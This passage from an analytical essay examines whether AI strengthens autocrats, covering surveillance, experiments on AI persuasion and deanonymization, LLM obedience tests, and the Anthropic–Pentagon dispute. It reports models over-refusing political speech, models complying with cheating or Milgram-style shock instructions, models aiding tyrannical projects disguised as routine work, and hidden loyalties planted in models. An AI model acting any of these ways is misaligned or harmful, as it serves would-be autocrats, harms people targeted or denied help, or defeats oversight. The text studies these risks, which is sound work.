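Evidence about language models is newer and mostly anecdotal. The simplest case is the censorship in Chinese models such as DeepSeek. Bernard notes that this censorship also covers Taiwan.

Less is known about the models that the state uses to monitor other people's words. In March 2025 the news site TechCrunch reported on a leaked database of 133,000 examples meant to help a language model flag politically sensitive posts in China. One example used an old saying about monkeys scattering when a tree falls, which refers to people who abandon a leader once he loses power. A keyword filter would probably have missed it. The database doesn't show who built the system or how well it worked.

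OpenAI reported a month earlier that it had banned accounts whose users had asked ChatGPT for help with the code and sales material for a monitoring tool. The users said the tool collected social media posts about protests in Western countries and sent reports to the Chinese authorities, but OpenAI could not confirm this. These cases are good evidence that people have tried to use language models for political surveillance, but they don't show how many agencies do so or whether anyone has gone to prison as a result.

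American immigration enforcement has left more of a public record. In April 2025 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) agreed to pay the software company Palantir about $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to help officers choose people to deport and track those who left the country. The contract shows what ICE wanted, but not how much the software has changed its decisions. In May 2025 the news site 404 Media reported that local police had searched Flock's national camera network on behalf of immigration officers, although ICE had no contract with Flock. These searches show the danger of scattered systems in practice, since residents of a town that bought cameras to find stolen cars may never have agreed to help with deportations.

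The clearest case of political monitoring involved foreign students and academics who had supported the Palestinians. News reports in March 2025 said that the State Department planned to use AI to search visa holders' social media posts. But at a trial that July, an ICE official testified that analysts had worked through a list of about 5,000 people, most of whose names came from a private website. A federal judge ruled in September that the government's policy violated the right to free speech. The testimony suggests that the government could target political speech with a list and some staff. AI might let it target more people in future, since software can read millions of accounts that no website has profiled.

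### Signs of a break with earlier trends

Most of this evidence fits earlier trends. Governments bought AI after unrest much as they bought weapons, and databases were already helping Chinese officials target activists more effectively before the officials had much AI. Two results from the study of Chinese police purchases fit less easily. Cameras had no measurable effect on unrest until police combined them with AI, and departments that bought AI later hired fewer officers.

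The camera result suggests that AI did something the older equipment couldn't do by itself. A camera without software only helps if somebody watches the recording and recognises a face. Facial recognition removes much of that work, so the police can identify people in a crowd whom no officer has ever met. But the comparison doesn't show that AI achieved more than the same money spent on informers or extra patrols would have. Xu also found that street cameras increased arrests, so cameras may have been useful to the police even if they did not reduce unrest overall.

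No study has yet measured the same outcome in the same places through several generations of technology, so whether AI breaks from the earlier trend has not been properly tested. Researchers would need to know how much unrest each new tool prevented, and whether AI prevented more than the earlier pattern would predict. Secrecy makes such a study unlikely in the countries where it matters most.

These studies provide even less evidence about advanced AI. Every government in them still needed human officers, as did the rulers in the studies of radio and the Stasi. The modest effects of face-matching systems are a poor guide to the effects of machines that could also decide whom to arrest, negotiate with a crowd or replace an officer who refuses to shoot.

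Future studies could learn more by tracking police staffing as well as protests. If forces that adopt AI keep shrinking while arrests stay level and unrest does not return, rulers' dependence on human enforcers will have started to weaken. If officers only move from the street to desk jobs, rulers will still be limited by the need to keep them loyal.

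## Experiments on persuasion, identification and obedience

Studies of police forces can't fully separate what AI does from what officers do with it. In an experiment, researchers can give an AI system and a person the same task and compare the results. Recent experiments have tested three abilities that matter to the claim that AI poses a new kind of threat: changing people's minds, identifying anonymous writers, and carrying out orders that a person might refuse.

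### Persuasion against debaters and canvassers

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested leading AI models against skilled human persuaders who had good reasons to try hard. Their four experiments involved 6,923 participants. In the first three, each participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a persuader for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell participants whether the persuader was a person or an AI. A comparison group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

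The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, and 19 professional canvassers, who had typically already held about 10,000 such conversations. The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

| Persuader | Average shift in opinion (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
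| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13 |

In the coaching, debaters practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place. This did not improve their results by a statistically significant amount. No individual debater or member of the public beat the AI's average. Among participants who at first opposed a proposal, 48 per cent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 per cent of those who talked to a person.

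The AI's advantage seems to come mainly from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of 37. Across all the groups, persuaders who made more claims changed more minds. False claims worked about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up.

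An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers casts doubt on the common fear that AI propaganda will work by tailoring its message to each person. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults across 707 political issues. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to increased persuasion by only 0.43 points on average. Telling it to use facts and evidence worked much better, making it 27 per cent more persuasive than simply telling it to persuade. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. However, the evidence on tailoring is mixed. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) cites a 2024 study in which messages matched to people's psychological profiles were significantly more persuasive than generic ones.

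The 2025 experiment also suggests that governments and large companies won't be the only ones with persuasive AI. Extra training made a small, freely available model about as persuasive as one of OpenAI's leading models of the time. Opposition parties and fraudsters could afford a model like that.

The fourth experiment in the 2026 study tested whether AI could also change what people do. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had long raised money for the charity increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and the AI by about 21 pence. This shows an effect on behaviour, but giving up part of a £1 bonus is a very small sacrifice.

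### How long the effect lasts, and who would listen

Most of the effect faded within months. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments, and 2,782 responded. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also become undetectable. In the 2025 experiment, 36 to 42 per cent of the effect remained after a month.

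This is far from the brainwashing Amodei fears, but he has in mind an AI companion that influences someone for years, and nobody has tested that. Repeated conversations might renew the effect each time it faded, or people might tire of them.

Thirteen points is still very large compared with the measured effects of ordinary campaigning. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) pooled 59 experiments on American political advertisements and found an average effect on people's intended vote of about 0.7 percentage points. Kalla and Broockman (2018) reviewed 49 field experiments and concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero.

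The comparison exaggerates what AI adds. People can change their minds more easily about a policy they have never thought much about than about which party to support, and an advertisement lasts seconds rather than 14 minutes. Human debaters also moved opinion by more than eight points under the same conditions, so much of the effect comes from the long private conversation itself. The AI moved opinion about four to eight points more than the human groups did.

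AI could, however, hold that conversation with millions of people at once, which no campaign has enough debaters to do. The reach would then depend on how many people agreed to talk. If one voter in 20 took part, average opinion across the electorate would shift by about 0.65 points at first, and about 0.1 points would remain several months later. Such a shift could decide a very close referendum, but it would not give anyone control of a country.

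The researchers paid their participants, so it is uncertain whether people would choose to listen. In the 2025 experiment, however, people could collect their payment after two exchanges, yet on average they continued for seven. Hundreds of millions of people also talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. A government that controlled its country's most popular chatbot would already have an audience, and it could slip its views into answers to ordinary questions. Hackenburg and colleagues note that labelling messages as AI-generated has not so far made them less persuasive, though people might learn to distrust what they know an AI has written.

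In a free election, both sides could use persuasive AI and their efforts might largely cancel out, though none of these experiments had rival AIs argue with the same person. The companies that supply the models would then gain influence, because they could decide which positions their models argue for. An autocrat could ban his opponents' systems. As with German radio in 1933, the effect would depend heavily on who controlled the medium, so persuasive AI would probably help a ruler who had already silenced his opponents more than one who still had to compete with them.

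### Putting names to anonymous accounts

People who criticise a government under a false name often rely on nobody having the time to work out who they are. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested how well language models could identify the person behind a false name.

In one test, researchers chose 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had publicly linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. The researchers removed the links and other direct identifiers, then asked an AI agent with web access to identify each person. It named 226 correctly (67 per cent) and 25 wrongly, and gave no name for almost all the rest. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4.

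In another test, the system had to find the accounts of 987 known people in a fixed pool of about 89,000 forum accounts. When it was set cautiously enough that 99 per cent of its answers were right, it found 45 per cent of them. An older method, which compares lists of attributes instead of interpreting text, found 0.1 per cent. At a looser setting, where 90 per cent of answers were right, the share the system found fell slowly as the pool grew, from 68 per cent among 1,000 candidates to 55 per cent among 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project about 45 per cent among a million candidates, but this is a rough extrapolation.

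These figures probably overstate the danger to a careful dissident. People who link an account to their professional profile may never have cared much about anonymity, and may have left more clues than someone who was hiding. When the researchers tried to match film fans across different discussion groups using only their opinions of films, the system identified only 2.8 per cent of them at the cautious setting. It did far better with people who had discussed many of the same films in both places, which suggests that the more someone writes, the harder it is to stay hidden.

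The most realistic test used interviews with scientists, which Anthropic had published after removing some personal details. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and appeared to name nine correctly and two wrongly. The researchers had to judge those matches themselves, and scientists who describe their own published research are unusually easy to trace.

Lermen and colleagues estimate that the agent does in minutes what could take a person hours. They do not claim that the models notice things a skilled investigator would miss. They did not test their estimate against human investigators, but the gap would be large even if the estimate were well off. If an investigator needed four hours per account, a million accounts would occupy 2,000 investigators for a year. At the prices in the study, the agent could attempt them all for $1 million to $4 million. At the error rate in the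 forum test, it would give the wrong name for about 74,000 accounts.

Many governments have simpler ways than AI to identify a writer. China has long required people to register online accounts with their real identities, and a court in a democracy can order a company to hand over a user's details. AI is most useful where those methods fail, such as on foreign platforms that ignore the government's requests. It also lets people with no legal authority, including a ruler's private supporters, identify writers. Because it works on old posts, people who wrote freely ten years ago cannot protect themselves by becoming careful now.

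### What Milgram's volunteers did

Easier identification helps a government find its opponents, but someone still has to punish them. The best-known evidence that ordinary people will hurt a stranger on command comes from the psychologist Stanley Milgram. In the early 1960s he told volunteers to give a man increasingly strong electric shocks whenever he got a memory question wrong. The shocks were fake and the man was part of the experiment. In the version that Milgram published in 1963, 65 per cent of volunteers went on to the highest level. If people are that obedient, replacing them with obedient machines might seem to change little.

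The 65 per cent obedience rate came from one version of Milgram's experiment. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) combined 21 versions, with 740 volunteers in total, and found that 43.6 per cent obeyed to the end. Obedience varied with how legitimate the experimenter seemed, how close the volunteer was to the victim, and whether other people pressed the volunteer to disobey. All of these can change quickly for a soldier facing a crowd.

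Some volunteers also seem to have guessed that nobody was in danger. Dolan (2019) describes an analysis of Milgram's unpublished data in which volunteers who believed the shocks were real tended to be more defiant. This suggests that Milgram's figures overstate how readily people would obey if they thought the harm was real.

In 2026 David Kaposi and David Sumeghy re-examined recordings of 136 sessions and questioned whether the "obedient" volunteers were following orders. Those who went to the end often broke the experiment's rules, most commonly by reading out the next question while the man was screaming. He could not hear it, so he was bound to get it wrong and be shocked again. According to PsyPost, the volunteers who quit had broken the rules less often. Robbins, in *Milgram's subjects were never aligned*, considers this a substantial reassessment of Milgram's work but not a total overthrow.

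An influential alternative explanation is "engaged followership", a willingness to do bad things for a cause that seems good, in this case science (Jarrett, 2017, *New analysis suggests most Milgram participants realised the "obedience experiments" were not really dangerous*). If that is right, a ruler has to keep his enforcers convinced that the cause is worthwhile, much as Hume thought. A machine would not need convincing in the same way, though someone would have to train it to obey.

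### Whether machines refuse

The most direct comparison between people and machines concerns cheating. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, ran 13 studies with more than 8,000 participants. In the basic task, participants reported die rolls and earned more for higher numbers, so they could profit by lying. Some participants handed the reporting to a machine or another person.

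People asked for more cheating when they could give a machine a general goal, such as making money, instead of exact instructions. Language models were far more likely than people to carry out an instruction to cheat as much as possible. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it. Automation may therefore weaken restraint, because the person giving an order feels less responsible for it and the machine receiving it is less likely to object. However, lying about a die roll is much less serious than shooting at a crowd, and developers can train later models to refuse more often.

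In *Open-source LLMs administer maximum electric shocks in a Milgram-like obedience experiment*, Pihlakas and Dagohoy (2026) gave 11 freely available models the role of Milgram's volunteer, with prewritten messages in place of the experimenter and the victim. Over 2,640 runs, most models reached or came close to the strongest shock before refusing, sometimes while expressing distress. Several of the models were small or old, and the work is a preprint by two independent researchers. The models had also almost certainly been trained on descriptions of Milgram's famous experiment, so they may have treated the scene as fiction, much as some of his volunteers apparently realized the shocks were fake.

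For governments, the way that experiment handled refusals matters more than its headline result. The software accepted replies only in a set format. If a model refused in the wrong format, the software discarded the refusal and asked again, and the model sometimes complied the second time. A government office that automated its work could unintentionally lose refusals in the same way, whereas a human clerk who refuses can at least tell a colleague.

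Other tests measure whether models will help someone gain power. In *The Dictatorship Eval* (March 2026), the political scientist Andrew Hall gave five leading models 138 scenarios based on the methods of past authoritarians. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 resisted every direct request, and Gemini 3.1 Pro resisted most of them. Grok 4 complied with half, and DeepSeek V3.2 with nearly 80 per cent. In one case Grok helped design a court reform that would end judicial independence while seeming to modernise the courts.

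All five models helped nearly every time when a request looked like routine technical work and only the wider project revealed its purpose. Human bureaucracies have the same weakness, since an official who maintains a database may never ask what the police do with it. Hall's results suggest that a model's refusal of an openly tyrannical order is weak evidence that it would refuse the everyday work of a tyranny. The results have not been peer reviewed, and Hall used AI models to score the answers.

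*PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested a broader range of requests on 24 models, half from American developers and half from Chinese ones. The models refused 23.6 per cent of requests to take power from somebody else. They refused 13.8 per cent when the loser would be one person and 41.3 per cent when it would be a whole society. The overall rate is low, but the requests specified no method, and many ambitions of this kind are lawful, such as wanting to take over a manager's job. The figures are therefore better evidence that models refuse more often when more is at stake than that they would help with a coup.

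The gap between models matters more than the average, because a ruler who can choose among suppliers needs only one whose model complies. In Martorell and colleagues' tests, models' refusal rates for power-related requests ranged from 1.0 to 35.1 per cent. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, by the research organisation FAR.AI, found a similar divide in whether models would try to persuade people of extreme views. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never agreed to, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro almost always did.

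AI models can also help a ruler by refusing requests. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same political requests, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented country. Chinese-developed models were much more likely to refuse when the setting was China. They refused especially often when asked to help people organise, even for a peaceful pro-government demonstration. Earlier research similarly found that Chinese censors tolerated a good deal of criticism but removed posts that could lead people to act together.

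The problem extends beyond Chinese models. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* found that ten commercial models refused 34 per cent of requests for material criticising restrictive governments, compared with 14 per cent for permissive ones. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) found that models routinely decline to help people get round rules, even when the rules are unjust or imposed by an illegitimate authority. A model trained to be cautious might therefore refuse both a police chief who wants a list of protesters and the protesters who want to stay off it, although the police chief has other ways to get the list.

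### From the laboratory to a society

Written persuasion is the only one of the three abilities in which researchers have shown AI beating the best people they could recruit, and the lead disappeared when the AI had to write as slowly as the people did. No ruler would slow down his own system that way, so the advantage is real in practice, but it comes more from speed than from understanding people. In identification, AI has mostly reduced the work required, which still matters a great deal to people who were protected because finding them took too much work.

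Obedience is harder to classify because it depends on what developers train a model to do. Language models obeyed dishonest instructions more readily than people did in the cheating experiments, but some models refused every openly authoritarian request. Human refusal also depends on circumstances. But a ruler can't change his soldiers' consciences before a crisis, while he may be able to retrain a model or choose another one.

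These experiments skip much of what makes political control difficult. The participants had agreed to talk, the anonymous writers had left enough clues to be identified, and the models had received a clear task. In a real country, some people would ignore the propaganda, others would stop posting, and officials might withhold the records that a system needs. Persuading a soldier to fire on his neighbours would also be much harder than moving someone's opinion of a policy by 13 points for an afternoon.

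Laboratory results can also understate the danger. Researchers can't ethically test years of propaganda on people who hear nothing else, or punish some participants to see whether the others fall silent. Their tests of commercial models also don't show how a system would behave if a security service trained it to obey. But an obedient answer is only text, so even after Grok helped design the court reform, somebody would still have to get it through parliament and make the judges accept it.

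## Which protective measures each answer favours

People who think AI speeds up old methods of control would put most of their effort into protecting independent parliaments and courts and updating the laws they enforce. A parliament or a judge can stop a court reform only while they are independent of the ruler who wants it. People who think AI could replace a ruler's soldiers and officials also want those protections, but doubt that a ruler with obedient machines would respect them. They would add rules about who can train, buy and command AI.

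### Stronger versions of old protections

The most straightforward repair is the change Amodei wants to American law, which lets agencies buy data they would otherwise need a warrant to collect. Phone apps record where their users go, and companies called data brokers buy these records, combine them and resell them. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a week or more of someone's past locations from a phone company. An agency that buys similar records from a broker can argue that it hasn't forced anyone to hand them over, so it needs no warrant. In April 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act to stop such purchases, but the Senate did not pass it.

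Warrants mostly limit what police can collect, whereas AI makes it easy to analyse data the state already holds. The law would therefore need to restrict searches of that data as well. For example, a police force with a year of number-plate records could need a judge's approval before searching them for cars that were near a protest. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei writes that recording every conversation on public streets would probably not violate the American constitution, and that AI could use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil liberties legislation or even a constitutional amendment.

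The European Union has restricted facial recognition more than the United States has. Since February 2025 its AI Act has banned anyone from building face databases by scraping pictures from the internet, and from using biometric data to infer a person's political opinions, religion or sexual orientation. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnap victim, preventing a terrorist attack or locating a suspect in a serious crime, and a court or independent authority has to approve each use. The United States has relied mostly on cities and states, starting with San Francisco's 2019 ban on police use.

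The European rules are weakest on recorded footage. A government can identify protesters by searching recordings the next day, and the Act classes systems that do this as high-risk instead of banning them. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, the earliest of them to December 2027. As of December 2026, the bans are in force but the Act's rules on later searches are not. Neither applies to systems used only for national security.

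Competition policy matters for much the same reason control of the transmitters mattered in Germany. If most people consult one company's chatbot, a government can change what they hear by pressuring only that company. Courts and newspapers can respond to many kinds of abuse, including ones no legislator foresaw, but only after somebody discovers them.

That is part of the reason Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as a general remedy, which means preparing now for harms that nobody can yet predict. In *AI as Normal Technology* they recommend mandatory reporting of AI accidents, legal protection for whistleblowers and researchers, and help for people who defend computer systems. They would also support institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press. They favour competition, including models that anyone can download, because organisations that all rely on one model share its faults.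 Governments can adjust such measures as evidence comes in. But resilience only works if people stay free to notice and correct mistakes, and a coup could end that freedom.

### Rules for AI that could replace soldiers and officials

Forethought therefore wants protections in place before AI can give meaningful help to someone plotting a coup. It first proposes that companies' written specifications for how a model should behave require AI to follow the law and refuse to assist a coup. It also proposes that several independent groups try to make each model break these rules.

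Training AI to obey the law is not enough by itself. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company trains an AI engineer to follow any legal instruction, and managers reject further ethical limits as harmful to productivity. The system could obey an instruction to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation of models, because no law forbids it. Forethought wants AI that does AI research to refuse this specific kind of instruction. Hall's tests suggest another gap, since models that refused every openly authoritarian request still helped with tyrannical projects when the work looked routine.

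To find a loyalty that someone has already hidden in a model, auditors would examine the model, its training data and its training code. Forethought also recommends security strong enough to stop a company's senior executives from tampering with a model. It also wants companies to disclose to outsiders how they use their computing power, which would make it harder for an executive to train a secret model.

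On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press report *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. Because the accord is voluntary, a chief executive with a hidden loyalty to protect could still withhold the records an auditor needs.

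Forethought advises governments to have their armed forces buy AI from several suppliers and to let nobody command enough of it to stage a coup. Each rule depends on the other, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose each supplier's machines have a 5 per cent chance of being secretly loyal to a particular general, independently of the other suppliers' machines. The army can buy all its machines from one company or a fifth from each of five.

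| Share of the machines a coup needs | Chance he has enough with one supplier | Chance he has enough with five |
|---|---|---|
| Up to a fifth | 5% | 23% |
| More than a fifth, up to two fifths | 5% | 2.3% |
| More than two fifths, up to three fifths | 5% | 0.1% |

If any one supplier's machines are enough, five suppliers make the general more likely to succeed, because he has five chances instead of one. Past coups have needed only a few battalions, so the first row may be the realistic one. A government would have to keep each supplier's and each commander's share of the machines too small for a coup. The calculation also leaves out the best argument for several suppliers, which is that the loyal machines could fight back.

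Limiting command of military AI is awkward in the United States because the constitution makes the president commander-in-chief of the armed forces. A workable rule might require a second person to approve certain uses, such as any deployment inside the country. Forethought also wants the legislature to have its own technical experts, so that legislators don't have to rely on the executive to report its own misuse.

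Forethought admits that a powerful leader could try to remove all these protections on the way to seizing power. It replies that some of them can't be removed by one person acting alone, and that leaders may consider a coup only when they see a clear opportunity. It also argues that even powerful people have reason to support limits now, since they don't know who will benefit if there are none. Weimar ministers, for instance, centralised German radio, which the Nazis then took over.

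Amodei's proposals overlap with these, but he focuses more on foreign autocracies. He would deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools and data centres. Inside democracies, he would ban mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He would allow autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy under close supervision, because democracies may need both to defend themselves. He also wants other countries to treat the worst uses of AI as crimes against humanity. He suggests that AI companies could publicly promise not to build private weapons stockpiles or use their products to manipulate public opinion in their favour.

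Most of these measures would do little for people who already live under an autocrat, since he is unlikely to impose them on himself. Chip controls are the main exception, because foreign governments can apply them without his consent. Forethought's analysis of safeguards covers only democracies.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department

Anthropic has tried to enforce part of Amodei's programme by contract. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the attempt in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Much of her account comes from Anthropic's witnesses, but the government left most of it undisputed.

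American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which the administration calls the Department of War, gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for the department were looser than those for ordinary customers, allowing offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

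In the autumn of 2025 the department demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It said Claude could not yet run lethal weapons reliably, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

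Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them, and gave the company until the afternoon of 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

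Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. The formal letter Anthropic received on 4 March was narrower, excluding the company from contracts involving national security systems. That same morning Emil Michael, the official whose memorandum justified the decision, emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to an agreement.

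### Two statutes and two rulings

The department relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Lin ruled for the company on 26 March and suspended the measures challenged in her court. But in April the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing. The court weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military obtains vital AI "during an active military conflict", according to reasoning quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

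Lin gave her final ruling on 27 August and found for Anthropic on almost every claim. She held that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had given it no chance to respond beforehand. The statute in her case covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would do so. Michael had warned in March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during a military operation. The government stopped pressing this claim after Anthropic gave evidence that it cannot alter or shut down a model once the department has installed it. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US judge strikes down Pentagon blacklist of Anthropic as illegal retaliation* that the government planned to appeal.

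A month later the D.C. Circuit ruled two to one for the department. The statute in that case is worded more broadly, and covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that restrictions Anthropic trains into Claude had stopped it from doing things government users asked for. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges held that the definition depends on what Anthropic does, not on its motive.

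The two courts also interpreted similar evidence differently. In 2025 Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Lin noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem, but the appeals court counted refusals to government users as support for the department. An Anthropic executive had also questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Lin thought it mattered that Amodei had told the department he had no objection. The appeals court thought the dispute had left officials unsure whether Claude would work when they needed it.

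Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress meant the law for threats such as foreign sabotage, not for an American company that openly builds safety limits into its products. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes her warning that a contractor must now accept the secretary's demands or "risk being designated a national security threat".

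The appeals court's ruling against Anthropic is narrower than Trump's original order, although Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) called it a victory for Trump and the Pentagon. According to ETV Bharat, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its own systems and stop contractors from using it in their defence work. The ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

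The case is not over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 18 November, the government urged the judges to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably grant the request, because it had reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

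### Why a contract is a weak safeguard

Anthropic could not have enforced its terms even if the department had accepted them. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California described them as a purely contractual limit, because the company cannot see what the department asks Claude to do. If an official had used the model for mass surveillance of Americans, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a leak.

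The department could also buy from another company. OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the break with Anthropic. Even Lin, who condemned almost everything the government did to Anthropic, wrote that the department is free to choose its supplier. A contract can therefore stop a government from using one company's AI in a certain way, but not from using a competitor's AI in the same way.

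Building the limits into the model would solve the first problem, which is why Forethought recommends technically enforced terms of service and lists them among the protections that nobody can remove alone. The D.C. Circuit's ruling undermines that recommendation. Katsas reasoned that the department had grounds to worry because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training". The department could remove Claude from its systems even though it could not remove the restrictions from Claude. If the ruling stands, the government has a legal reason to exclude a supplier whose AI might refuse an order.

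Other companies have noticed what Anthropic's refusal cost. Anthropic told Lin's court that its 2026 revenue would fall by several billion dollars if the government reinstated all its measures. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that federal contractors who rely on Anthropic's models face legal risk and disruption, which gives them a reason to prefer suppliers with fewer scruples. Varona's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its request for a rehearing, argues that American companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

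America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* makes a serious democratic argument for the other side. It holds that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the people, and that a supplier able to withhold vital technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Voters can't remove Amodei, and anyone who fears that the head of an AI company might seize power should hesitate to give one a veto over an army, however sensible Amodei's first two objections are.

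But the department's position protects citizens only as far as the law does, and American law still lets the government buy and analyse a great deal of personal data. The department asked for every lawful use, though it did not announce a plan for mass surveillance. Congress could settle the matter by prohibiting the disputed uses. A statute would bind the department whichever company it bought from, and elected representatives would have set the limits. If a later president ignored the statute, a model trained to follow the law could still refuse, and its supplier would be in a much stronger position than a supplier enforcing its own preferences.

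Anthropic's refusal made the demand public, which a quieter company would not have done. Lin's injunction held off the government's measures for more than five months while both sides had to produce evidence. The courts did what people who trust older institutions expect of them, but only because the company could afford to fight two cases at once.

### How the measures compare

The ratings below are rough judgements of how much each measure would help a democracy at risk of losing its freedom.

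| Measure | Limit on power it protects | Value if AI is an accelerant | Value if AI is new in kind | Legal position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warrants and limits on bought data | Difficulty of finding opponents | High | Medium | US agencies can buy much data without a warrant |
| Limits on facial recognition | Anonymity in a crowd | High | Medium | EU bans most live police use; US rules vary by place |
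| Competition policy | Need to win over several companies | Medium | High | General competition law applies |
| Independent courts and press | Ability to expose and stop abuses | High | High while officials obey | Protection varies by country |
| AI that follows the law | Refusal by those who carry out orders | Low | High | Mostly company policy; trained limits can count against a US military supplier |
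| Audits for hidden loyalties | Chance of exposing a plot | Low | High | White House accord promises outside auditors, voluntarily |
| Several military suppliers and limits on command | Number of people a coup needs | Low | High | The president commands all US forces |
| Chip controls | Dependence on foreign suppliers | Low | Medium | US controls since 2022, with later changes |
| Ban on mass surveillance and propaganda at home | Private opposition and independent opinion | High | High | No complete US ban |

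Privacy law gets only a medium rating in the fourth column because a ruler who no longer needs human enforcers could break it openly. Before that point, it would still make it harder for him to find the officials and officers most likely to resist. The low ratings for audits and command limits reflect how little they would change today, when people still do most of the work.

### Where the measures conflict

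Wide access to AI and tight control of it guard against different dangers. Tight control can leave only a few people with access to the best models, which is the danger Forethought fears. If anyone can download a model, opposition parties benefit too, but no supplier can stop a government from retraining it so that it no longer refuses requests.

Kapoor and Narayanan lean towards openness. Forethought proposes that companies share their strongest systems with several independent groups while guarding the versions that have no safeguards. The effect of such sharing depends largely on which groups get access. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would deploy its Mythos model for defensive cybersecurity. It then gave government partners access, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California cites news reports that the National Security Agency had begun to use the model.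 This may make computer networks safer, but if executive agencies get powerful models before the legislature, the courts or the press do, that adds to their existing advantage over the institutions that are supposed to restrain them.

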